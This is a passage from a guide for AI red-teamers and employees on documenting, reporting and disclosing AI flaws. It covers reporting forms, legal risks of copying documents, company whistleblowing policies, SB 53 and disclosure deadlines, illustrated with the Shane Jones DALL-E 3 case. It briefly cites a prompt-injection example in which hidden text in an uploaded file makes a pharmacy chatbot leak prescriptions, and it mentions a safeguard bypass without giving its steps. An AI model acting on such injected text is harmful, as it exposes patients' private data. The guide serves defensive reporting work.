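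A complete log helps protect the tester from accusations of cherry-picking. At DEF CON the software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not show the judges only the failures. Staff testing an internal system can usually leave the full log on that system and cite its location. Session numbers let engineers find the matching server records. The tester should log correspondence just as carefully, with the date, recipient, ticket number and reply. Jones could answer Microsoft's statement about its internal channels because he had kept the reply that closed his case.

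### The FLARE-AI form

A tester who has all this may still not know where to send it. For the FLARE-AI study, published in June 2026, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security researchers and the groups that run incident databases. The systems overlapped but collected very different information. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Developers told the researchers that they needed the version, the access route and the user's location to fix a problem, yet most forms collected only the model's name. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports: Anthropic's vulnerability form, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies and researchers handle security vulnerabilities, and the public AI Incident Database.

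The researchers' own form, also called FLARE-AI, first asks about existing harm, malicious use and sexual images of children, then shows the reporter only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has about 30. Contact details are optional. The reporter can download the finished report without the site storing it, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the team changed the form in response. The study does not measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

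For an employee, the safest use of FLARE-AI is as a template. The tester can copy its headings, fill them in on a company computer and submit the result through an internal channel, so that nothing confidential leaves the company. Sending the report to outsiders is riskier, and the right recipient depends on the flaw:

- A developer's own form suits someone whose employer builds on another company's model, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's.
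- The CERT Coordination Center accepts vulnerabilities in any company's systems, so it could take a report about hidden text that makes a chatbot leak prescriptions. Flaw A needs no attacker and probably falls outside its scope.
- The AI Incident Database has a much broader scope, but it is public, so an employee who writes to it should expect the report to become public too.
- CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is the only US government body among the 12, and its form is for security incidents.

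FLARE-AI does not prepare complaints in the format a particular regulator requires. Leaving out a name also does not guarantee anonymity. In Flaw C, perhaps only five people know that the company never switched on the biological weapons monitor, so an anonymous report about it would point to them.

### Material that nobody should store or send on

Sexual images of children, whether photographs or AI output, need different handling from other evidence. Longpre and colleagues point out that possessing or submitting such an image may be a crime, even if the person only wanted to document a flaw. Of the 12 systems they surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on this.

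If a model produces a child sexual abuse image, the tester should stop at once, since each further trial could create another illegal image. The tester should not take a screenshot, save the picture, attach it to a ticket or email it to a manager. Child-safety experts consulted for the study recommended two separate reports. The first gives detailed evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, following that body's instructions. The second goes to the developer, contains no images and gives only the type of risk and the model involved. Some of the experts would also leave out any free-text description. A lawyer or the specialist body can advise on anything already stored on the tester's computer.

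This affects the planning of ordinary tests too. Someone measuring Flaw A should write prompts that clearly describe adults, and stop if the person in a picture looks like a child.

### What an employee may copy

An employee can prove Flaw A without company documents. In Flaw B, the company falsely assures parents and investors that a chatbot safeguard works, and the proof that managers knew otherwise is probably in internal messages. Employees have usually signed non-disclosure agreements, and the messages may contain trade secrets.

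A US law, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), protects red-teamers from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal, and it extends to contractors and consultants. Employers must mention it in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information, or refer there to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that does neither cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee in a trade-secret lawsuit.

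The tester in Flaw B could therefore describe the internal messages to a lawyer, who could help decide whether it was illegal to mislead parents or investors. But the immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, friends or safety researchers, or protect someone who thinks a product is dangerous but suspects no violation of law. It applies only to trade-secret claims, so an employer may still sue for breach of contract. The statute also states that it does not excuse unlawful access to material. It refers to "disclosure", and the law firm Pepper Hamilton (2019) asked whether an employee is immune for taking files as well as for passing them on, so a tester should not assume that the immunity covers both.

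Courts usually weigh the circumstances to decide whether an employee was entitled to take documents. In one influential case, a federal appeals court ruled against an employee named Niswander, who had handed over company documents in a lawsuit against her employer. According to the law firm Plunkett Cooney, she admitted that the documents did not support her claims in that lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *Self-Help Discovery Carries Serious Risks in Employment Disputes* lists the six factors the court set out: how the employee got the document, who received it, what it contained, why the employee disclosed it, what the employer's privacy policy covered, and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

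Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the bank BofI, reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators, and the bank sued him over the files he had taken. In 2017 a federal court in California ruled that, for his disclosures to regulators, the public interest in protecting whistleblowers clearly outweighed the bank's confidentiality agreement, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The court left a jury to decide whether he had taken only what was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. It had little sympathy for his argument that the law also protected his alleged leaks to *The New York Times*, according to the law firm Littler.

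Erhart's handling of the files had made his position harder to defend. Orrick's *Whistleblower's Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017) describes how he copied audit findings and bank account details to a personal USB drive, opened files on his girlfriend's computer, and emailed his mother a spreadsheet of customers' social security numbers, which he said was for safekeeping. The court did not reject his defence over the family disclosures, but he had to justify exposing customers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

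Two New Jersey cases show how hard the outcome is to predict. An employee named Quinlan copied 1,800 pages, some with colleagues' salaries and social security numbers, and gave them to her lawyers for a discrimination claim. Her employer, Curtiss-Wright, dismissed her when it found out, as Fisher Phillips recounts. In 2010 the state's supreme court upheld a multimillion-dollar verdict in her favour. In a later case, Saavedra, the same court said its earlier decision did not prevent the state from prosecuting employees who take documents. National Law Review's *New Jersey Supreme Court Addresses Criminal Liability of Whistleblowers* quotes the court's warning that "the risk of self-help is high".

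A tester can often preserve evidence without copying it. A private note can record a document's title, date and location, but not its contents, so that a lawyer or regulator knows what to ask for. Attaching the test results to an internal ticket leaves a copy in the company's records, and the tester needs to keep only the ticket number and date. A tester who still thinks a copy is essential should explain why to a lawyer before taking anything out of the company. Even forwarding files to a personal email account can lead to years of dispute. Seyfarth describes a case in which a US Labor Department appeals board overturned a ruling for the employer, but only so that a judge could hold a hearing on whether the law protected the employee's actions.

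Some mistakes give an employer a reason for dismissal that has nothing to do with the flaw. The clearest are opening systems without permission, downloading whole folders to find one message, and sharing customers' data with relatives. Deleting files is another. In a statement quoted in the *Erhart Order* (2016), Erhart said that after giving documents to the regulator he deleted some emails and files from his laptop to make it harder for the bank to follow his trail. A tester who does the same may destroy useful evidence and gives the company grounds to say they had something to hide.

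## Reporting inside the company, and where the report goes

A tester who has documented a flaw has to decide how to classify it, because companies handle different kinds of report differently. At OpenAI, someone who reports misconduct can expect an investigation and an update within 30 days, but a report that a model is unsafe gets a review with no deadline. OpenAI has published more of its procedure than any other large AI developer, so a report is easiest to follow there.

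### A report's route through OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) issued the current version of its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, including paid outside red-teamers. The policy defines misconduct as breaking a law, regulation or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The company's examples include unsafe model outputs, gaps in red-teaming and weak protection against a known misuse.

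OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns first during ordinary work, such as at a research meeting or a launch review, because judging these concerns takes a lot of context. Anyone who is unsure how to do that, feels uncomfortable doing it or thinks the problem needs more attention can go to the Compliance team at any time. They can also use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages and which accepts anonymous written or spoken reports. Compliance can exchange messages with anonymous reporters through the line, and OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata that would identify them.

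If the report alleges misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the reporter hears back within 30 days. OpenAI may also tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.

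Compliance handles safety concerns differently. It reviews them with "relevant subject matter experts", who may conclude that the appropriate people have made the decision or are making it, and the matter can end there. Otherwise Compliance can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on the risks of new models) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for acknowledging the concern, giving an update or reaching a decision. It promises that Compliance will tell people who report anonymously when the review is over, and warns that some employees may not be completely satisfied with the result.

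OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, since the process exists to give staff more ways to contribute to safety decisions so that the company can make the best ones. The reviewers are supposed to find out whether the right people are deciding and whether they have enough information.

That reason is sensible but incomplete. An investigator looks for a broken rule, and often nobody has broken one. Two competent engineers can disagree about whether a 6% failure rate is tolerable, and interviewing witnesses will not settle the disagreement. The review also covers who decided and what they knew, which are two of the three questions that separate a reasoned decision from a failure to act. It leaves out the third, whether the company told the people exposed to the flaw.

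But the reviewers have weaker tools than the investigators. The policy does not direct the reviewers to collect documents, interview anyone or check for conflicts of interest. It also does not stop Compliance from relying on an expert from the product team that played down the flaw.

This policy would treat the three invented flaws differently. Flaw A, the image generator that sexualises a nurse, is a safety concern and would get a review. Flaw B, the false assurance about a chatbot safeguard, could be misconduct, because misleading investors may be fraud.

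Flaw C, the missing safeguard against biological weapons, could count as a safety concern or as misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for managing severe risks, as an example of a safety concern. But SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and breaking the law is misconduct. A tester who finds Flaw C should therefore report it as both and name the statute. Doing so gives Compliance a reason to open an investigation and makes the 30-day update apply.

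OpenAI allows staff to report to an outside authority without telling the company or using these channels first, and the policy links to the California attorney general's whistleblower page. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the policy that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden, subject to the right to make protected disclosures.

### What OpenAI changed, and what is still missing

The previous version, which OpenAI (2024) published that October, was three pages long. It treated AI safety as a matter for investigation only if someone had broken a law, regulation or company policy. It classed objections to a launch or a research plan as "business or policy" concerns, which went to the teams responsible for the subject. That could mean the team whose decision the employee was disputing. People who made reports might get feedback "on a case-by-case basis".

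The legal department also had a central role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that the lawyers who received reports would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Since January, Compliance has run the process, and safety concerns have their own path to the board.

Two smaller changes to OpenAI's policy matter to red-teamers. The company has dropped the 2024 policy's request that people who raised concerns not investigate for themselves, which was an odd thing to ask of people whose job is testing. The 2024 policy also forbade staff to try to find out who had sent an anonymous report, a useful protection that is missing from the main text of the new policy.

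The most detailed outside assessment is the AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI) *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It found that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the 2024 version of the policy, including three of the five it considered critical: the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the new time limits. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so the score reflects how closely the policy matches them more than how much they influenced it.

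The score is also a little generous to OpenAI from a red-teamer's point of view. AIWI credits the company with the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update without noting that both apply only to reports of misconduct. Someone reporting an unsafe model now has a clearer route but still doesn't know when to expect an answer.

AIWI lists many remaining gaps in OpenAI's policy. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated way to appeal or to take the matter directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy does not explain how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources or executives. Only the European appendix requires the reporter's consent before OpenAI shares their identity beyond authorised staff. It is unclear whether an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate where no statute already prohibits retaliation. OpenAI does not commit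 to measuring how well the system works or to publishing any results. AIWI accepts that the company may do some of these things without having written them down, but an employee deciding whether to trust the channel can rely only on the written policy.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees can report anonymously through a platform run by an outside firm, NAVEX. Research partners and evaluation organisations can apparently use it too, although AIWI wanted to confirm this. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer's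 conduct.

Naming one officer to receive reports makes it clear who has to answer them, and this officer should understand the subject. But the officer was probably involved in many of the decisions that employees complain about. Sending complaints about those decisions to the president avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though the president is also an executive and has much the same commercial interests.

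Few of Anthropic's competitors have gone even this far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies and found that only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study graded written commitments, so some of those seven may have internal auditors that their frameworks don't mention.

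Anthropic (2026) revised its reporting policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach the RSP. This should help a tester who notices a missing safeguard but does not know whether the company has changed the rule, because they can ask before making an accusation.

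AIWI was most impressed by Anthropic's promise to check compliance with the policy through ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews. No other frontier developer had made such a promise. Anthropic had previously shared some information informally, in a review with METR, about how often staff used the system. AIWI wants it to publish such figures regularly.

The policy's main weakness is its narrow scope. Flaw C fits the policy well, but Flaw A does not fit at all because a sexualised picture of a nurse is not a catastrophe. Anthropic says other policies cover violations outside the RSP, but it had not published those policies as of December 2025.

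### What the other companies publish

AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for all of these documents to be made public, and more than 35 signatories have joined. One company, which The Information does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's *AI Companies* grades firms on transparency alone. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, how it resolved them and how many of the people who made them later left. None of the frontier developers AIWI graded had reached Level 2.

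Publishing information about internal whistleblowing is not unusual. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. A published whistleblowing policy can still be bad, but outsiders can find its faults, as they did with OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 and had not explained why, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's regular grading of AI companies. Google's general code of conduct lists places to report concerns, forbids retaliation, and covers both employees and contract workers. The company also described its investigation timeframes in the institute's survey. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has one paragraph on governance, which mentions "escalation procedures" but no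 channel through which a worried engineer could start one.

Meta's code of conduct describes reporting channels and investigations, links to an integrity line and refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy". In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy of that policy.

xAI told the institute that it had someone overseeing whistleblowing, with independent investigations and protection from retaliation, but it had not published a policy either. Its safety framework of December 2025 declares that it complies with SB 53, as xAI (2025) puts it on the first page. That declaration refers to the part of the act that covers frameworks and transparency. The duty to provide a reporting channel is in the state's Labor Code, so the statement tells an employee nothing about it. In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn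 of an incident, with no procedure for doing it.

Microsoft has changed more. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that a new security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, would make it easier for staff to raise cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *Microsoft says new protocols address whistleblower concerns* (2024). Microsoft also began to count security in performance reviews and bonuses. These changes would have done little to help Shane Jones, whose first report failed because he had not found a threat to Microsoft's network.

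In November 2025, Smith announced a more relevant change, a new section of the company's Integrity Portal called "Trusted Technology Review". According to his memo, which GeekWire published in full, employees can use it to report practices that may violate Microsoft's policies on developing and deploying technology. They can report anonymously, and the usual ban on retaliation applies. The announcement followed months of protest over Israel's use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services in the war in Gaza. Its wording is broad enough to cover complaints about image generators, though they did not prompt it.

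Reports made through the portal go to a central team, and the people who file them can check their status there. This is an improvement on the email alias Jones complained about in 2024, which gave people no tracking number. Smith promised in his memo that the company would follow up, but he gave no deadline and didn't say whether a report would reach the team that makes the product. Someone reporting Flaw A through the portal should name the policy that the pictures violate, because the new section is for policy violations, not bad outputs in general.

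In July 2025, AI companies' whistleblowing policies scored well below ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI 3.56, Anthropic and Meta 2.44 each, xAI 2.32 and Google DeepMind 1.54, compared with 8.35 for the standard on the same criteria. These scores are a rough guide, since they predate the current OpenAI and Anthropic policies and partly reflect secrecy. One criterion was whether people could easily find the policy.

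### The channel California requires

California's SB 53 added a section to the Labor Code that requires large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the section. Covered employees can use the process if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The Institute for Law and AI thinks employees who are not "covered" can most likely use it too when reporting a violation of law.

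The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response. If the report is anonymous, this requires a system that can carry messages both ways.

The developer must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is the strongest part of the design, because a qualifying report reaches the directors within about three months, whatever the managers think of it. Under OpenAI's policy, by contrast, Compliance chooses whether a safety concern goes to the board. The developer does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses of wrongdoing, although the statute does not expressly forbid doing so.

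Finally, the developer must tell covered employees about these rights. It can either keep a notice posted in its workplaces and give new and remote staff an equivalent notice, or send every covered employee a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it.

Of the three invented flaws, only Flaw C clearly qualifies under the act. Flaw A threatens nobody's life. Flaw B involves a false statement about distressed teenagers, but the act's rule against false statements concerns catastrophic risk. Another limit, which the Institute for Law and AI points out, is that employees need only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation.

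It is uncertain which companies have to comply. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. In late January 2026 the institute wrote that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests. The same week, Miles Kodama and Michael Chen published a guide for lab staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), which lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies governed by Californian and EU rules. The statements are compatible because the guide covers both jurisdictions and companies often keep their computing figures private. An employee of any other company should ask it whether it considers itself a large frontier developer.

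The table below therefore uses SB 53 as a yardstick and does not show who is breaking the law. A company can also follow a practice it has never published.

| Company and date of evidence | Anonymous reports | Updates to the reporter | Sharing with officers and directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's requirement | Yes | Monthly | At least quarterly |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Misconduct: within 30 days. Safety: no schedule | Possible referral to board committees, no schedule |
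| Anthropic, December 2025 | Yes, for RSP breaches | No schedule mentioned in AIWI's review | None mentioned in AIWI's review |
| Google DeepMind, November 2025 and April 2026 | Code of conduct lists channels; no full policy published | Timeframes described in a survey answer | None in its safety framework |
| Meta, November 2025 | Public integrity line; full policy not published | No published schedule found | No published schedule found |
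| xAI, November 2025 and June 2026 | Mechanisms described in a survey answer; no policy published | None in its safety framework | None in its safety framework |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Yes, through the Integrity Portal | Reporter can check status; no schedule in the memo | None in the memo |

AIWI found the same shortfalls in OpenAI's policy, and no promise to notify staff of their rights each year. It also faulted the company for having no separate process for accusations against senior leaders. Such a process would be good practice, but the statute doesn't require one. It only exempts the accused person from the quarterly sharing. AIWI did praise OpenAI for not limiting the anonymous line to covered employees, which means the company doesn't have to decide whether a tester's job title qualifies before the tester can use it.

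### Whether to report internally first

The best reason to report inside the company first is that the company can fix the flaw. A regulator can investigate or sue, which may take years, while an engineer with access to the product can sometimes change a filter the same afternoon. Internal staff can also tell whether the flaw is already known, whether a repair is under way and whether the tester has misunderstood something. Once the company has received a clear report, it also can't plausibly claim that it didn't know about the flaw.

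Most people who eventually report a problem outside their company have first reported it inside. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers for useful tips, had first raised the matter internally, according to the commission's 2021 report, which AIWI cites. The figure is weak evidence of whether internal reporting works, because people whose companies promptly fixed the problem had no reason to go to the SEC and so aren't counted.

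AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This may be because internal reporting catches problems early, but well-run firms may also both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The study covers corporate misconduct in general, not AI models specifically.

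One argument against reporting internally is that the report may go to company lawyers, who have to act for the company. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders in general to avoid internal channels, especially those that a legal department handles. An internal report also alerts any wrongdoers, who may then hide evidence. Reporting only internally can leave the employee with less legal protection, because the whistleblower provisions of Dodd-Frank, a major US financial law, cover only people who have also reported to the SEC.

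Employees who report internally also risk punishment. AIWI cites one count in which more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. But most whistleblowers start internally, so the figure alone does not show that reporting outside the company is safer.

Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. These accounts come from volunteers, so they cannot show how common such fears are, but a channel that staff are afraid to ask about will miss reports even if the policy is well written.

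Whether to report internally first depends on the flaw. With Flaw A, the tester should almost always do so, because the evidence is in the public product and nobody can destroy it, the managers have probably done nothing worse than overlook a problem, and the fix could be quick. With Flaw B, the people who would handle the report may have approved the false statement, and the proof is in messages they control.

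Flaw C is in between. If the monitor is off by mistake, an internal report is the fastest way to get it switched on. If a senior executive turned it off to meet a launch date, the same report could identify the tester to the person with the most to lose. AIWI suggests asking whether senior management is likely to be unaware of the problem, how the company has treated earlier reporters, and what the company can take back under the employee's contract and share agreements. It also recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, which is sound advice for B, and for C if the tester suspects the monitor is off on purpose.

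### A checklist for a sound channel

A tester can judge a channel before using it by checking the written policy for six things. If the policy doesn't cover one of them, the tester can ask Compliance, anonymously if necessary.

- A tracking number that lets the reporter check progress and add evidence, even without giving a name. Microsoft's portal offers a status check.
- A named owner, meaning a person or post that has to answer the report and has the authority to get the flaw fixed. Anthropic's policy names the Responsible Scaling Officer. A shared inbox is not an owner.
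- A response time for safety reports, with separate dates for acknowledgement, regular updates and a decision. OpenAI's two days and 30 days would be a good start if they applied to unsafe models as well as to misconduct.
- A conflict-of-interest rule that keeps the report away from anyone whose decision, launch or bonus it threatens. The rule should say who takes over when the complaint is about the channel's own head or the chief executive.
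- An appeal to someone who did not take part in the first decision. For serious risks this should be a board committee, and the reporter should be able to reach it directly.
- Board reporting at fixed intervals, covering the concerns that management rejected as well as those it accepted. SB 53's quarterly rule is the model. Directors who see only the cases that Compliance chose to escalate cannot tell whether it is choosing well.

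Few channels would meet every criterion, and a missing item is not always a reason to avoid the channel. The tester can often fill the gap by asking in the report for a reference number, the name of the person who will decide and a date for the answer. If Compliance will not provide any of these, the tester should keep that reply with the test results.

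## How long to wait and what to publish

If a company doesn't say when it will answer, the tester has to set a deadline. Security researchers do this routinely. Under coordinated disclosure, they report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish it once the vendor has fixed it or a deadline has passed. An employee can use the same timetable, but few employees are free to publish, so most should write to the board or a regulator if the company misses the deadline.

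### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that the imaginary pharmacy chatbot reveals other patients' prescriptions when someone uploads a file containing hidden text. The researcher writes privately to the vendor, explains how to reproduce the leak and gives a publication date. The vendor acknowledges the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days under its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The vendor's engineers then try to reproduce the leak and, if they can, write and release a fix.

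The researcher should check the fix. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, has found several times that a vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. The last step is to publish, which tells users why they should update and helps other developers avoid the same mistake.

When a vendor stops replying, researchers can publish after giving the vendor notice or ask the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) for help, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. CERT/CC checks the report, decides whether to take the case and, if it does, tries to reach the vendor itself.

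Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) sets out how vendors should receive reports and disclose vulnerabilities to users. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, 2019) covers the work between those two steps, from processing a report to repairing the product. According to Security Boulevard (2021), the second standard requires the vendor to verify that the problem is real and, if it is, find a solution as soon as possible. The standards are voluntary, but a tester can cite them when a vendor closes a report without trying to reproduce the problem.

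### The deadlines

CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and thinks a shorter deadline would not help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix, because researchers who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. It tells vendors its publication plans in advance and publishes their statements even when they disagree with its assessment.

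Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero used to allow vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, it usually published them then.

On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whatever the vendor has done, and will cut that to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI models have made attackers much more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret after the patch gives users a false sense of safety.

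Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which cut the time the company gives other vendors from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. The deadline falls to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a vendor does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

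### Why a fixed date gives leverage

Without a deadline, a vendor loses little by waiting. Its customers do not know about the flaw, and its engineers have other work. A publication date makes delay riskier for the vendor and gives its security staff an argument for assigning someone to the repair.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. After Google's Project Zero team introduced deadlines, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 vulnerabilities in time, as of July 2025. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero is judging its own policy without a control group, and software companies had other reasons to improve over the same years. Still, the figures at least show that most vendors can meet a 90-day deadline.

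The deadline also works because vendors believe it. Google extended it in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Google also states it in the same words in its first message to every vendor, so it is hard to mistake for a personal threat. If a vendor says it will not fix a flaw, Project Zero stops waiting and publishes the technical details with the label "WontFix" and its own assessment of the vendor's response.

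An employee with a single report has no such record, but they can still put a date in the first message and name the person they will write to next. This gives the manager a reason to act before then. They should describe writing to that person as the normal next step and ask for nothing in return. Under its bounty rules, Anthropic denies legal protection to anyone whose disclosure involves threats, and an employer is likely to take an employee's threat at least as badly.

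Deadlines also have drawbacks. Vendors told Project Zero that they might fix a flaw with a deadline before a more serious one that has none, and that a company unable to meet a strict deadline might stop trying. A tester should therefore ask what other flaws the company is fixing. If the company shows that it is working on a more dangerous one, waiting a few more weeks may be reasonable.

### Jones's letters against the clock

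Jones wrote in his open letter that he had found the DALL-E 3 bypass two weeks earlier, or around 30 November 2023. A disclosure deadline normally runs from the day the vendor receives the report, and he reported to Microsoft and OpenAI on different days.

| Jones's step | Since he found the bypass (about 30 November) | Since he told Microsoft (1 December) | Since he told OpenAI (9 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
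| Open letter, 14 December | 14 days | 13 days | 5 days |
| Letters to lawmakers, 30 January | 61 days | 60 days | 52 days |
| Letter to the FTC, 6 March | 97 days | 96 days | 88 days |

Jones posted his open letter much too early by any of these deadlines. Counted from his report to OpenAI, Anthropic's new 30-day limit would have ended on 8 January, CERT/CC's 45 days on 23 January and Project Zero's 90 days on 8 March. He also told his managers about the letter only after posting it, whereas CERT/CC warns vendors before it publishes. When OpenAI did not reply, he could have asked CERT/CC to try contacting the company, though it might have declined the case.

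OpenAI's bounty rules at the time required researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until the company authorised its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Those rules probably did not cover Jones's report, because the programme's page, as quoted by TechTarget, excluded problems with the content of a model's responses unless they also affected security.

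However, these deadlines mainly govern technical details, and Jones published none. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing that it had found a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, and contains nothing that would help an attacker (Willis, 2025). One entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a macOS flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. A similar notice from Jones about DALL-E 3 would look unremarkable today. His mistake was to call for the model's withdrawal after only five days.

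His letters to lawmakers came after CERT/CC's deadline but before Project Zero's. Those deadlines apply to publication, not to private letters to public officials, but GeekWire obtained the letter and reported on it the same day.

By 6 March, Jones had waited more than 90 days since reporting the bypass to Microsoft and almost 90 since reporting it to OpenAI. But the FTC letter mainly concerned another flaw, the sexualised images that Copilot Designer produced from innocent prompts. The bypass dates do not show how long Microsoft had known about these images. The earliest dated description of them in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* is his internal post of 14 February, 21 days before the FTC letter. The post mentions earlier reports but does not give their dates.

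The uncertainty matters less because, by Jones's account, Microsoft had already refused to withdraw the product, add a warning or change its age rating. Under Project Zero's approach, the wait ends if the company refuses to act. Security practice therefore supports his decision to go outside the company in March much more strongly than his earlier one in December.

### Where the comparison with software fails

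Project Zero's researchers are Google employees. When they find a flaw in Chrome or Android, they report it through the same process an outsider would use. So an employee can work to a public deadline if the employer has agreed to it in advance. Most employees have no such agreement and owe their employer confidentiality. CERT/CC advises anyone bound by a non-disclosure agreement to consider its legal implications before reporting a vulnerability.

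Safe harbours do little to help employee red-teamers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued for them in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, but for independent researchers. Companies that adopt HackerOne's version promise not to sue, make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim. But an employee's main fear is usually losing their job, and a promise not to sue doesn't prevent dismissal. The safe harbour also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If OpenAI had offered Jones one in 2023, Microsoft could still have disciplined him.

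People who set deadlines also assume that the vendor can produce a fix. In 2023 OpenAI wrote on its bounty page that model safety problems did not suit a bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs", according to TechTarget. Such problems are hard to fix, as Microsoft's attempt to repair Copilot Designer by blocking certain prompts illustrates. If the only thorough repair is to retrain the model, 90 days may be too short.

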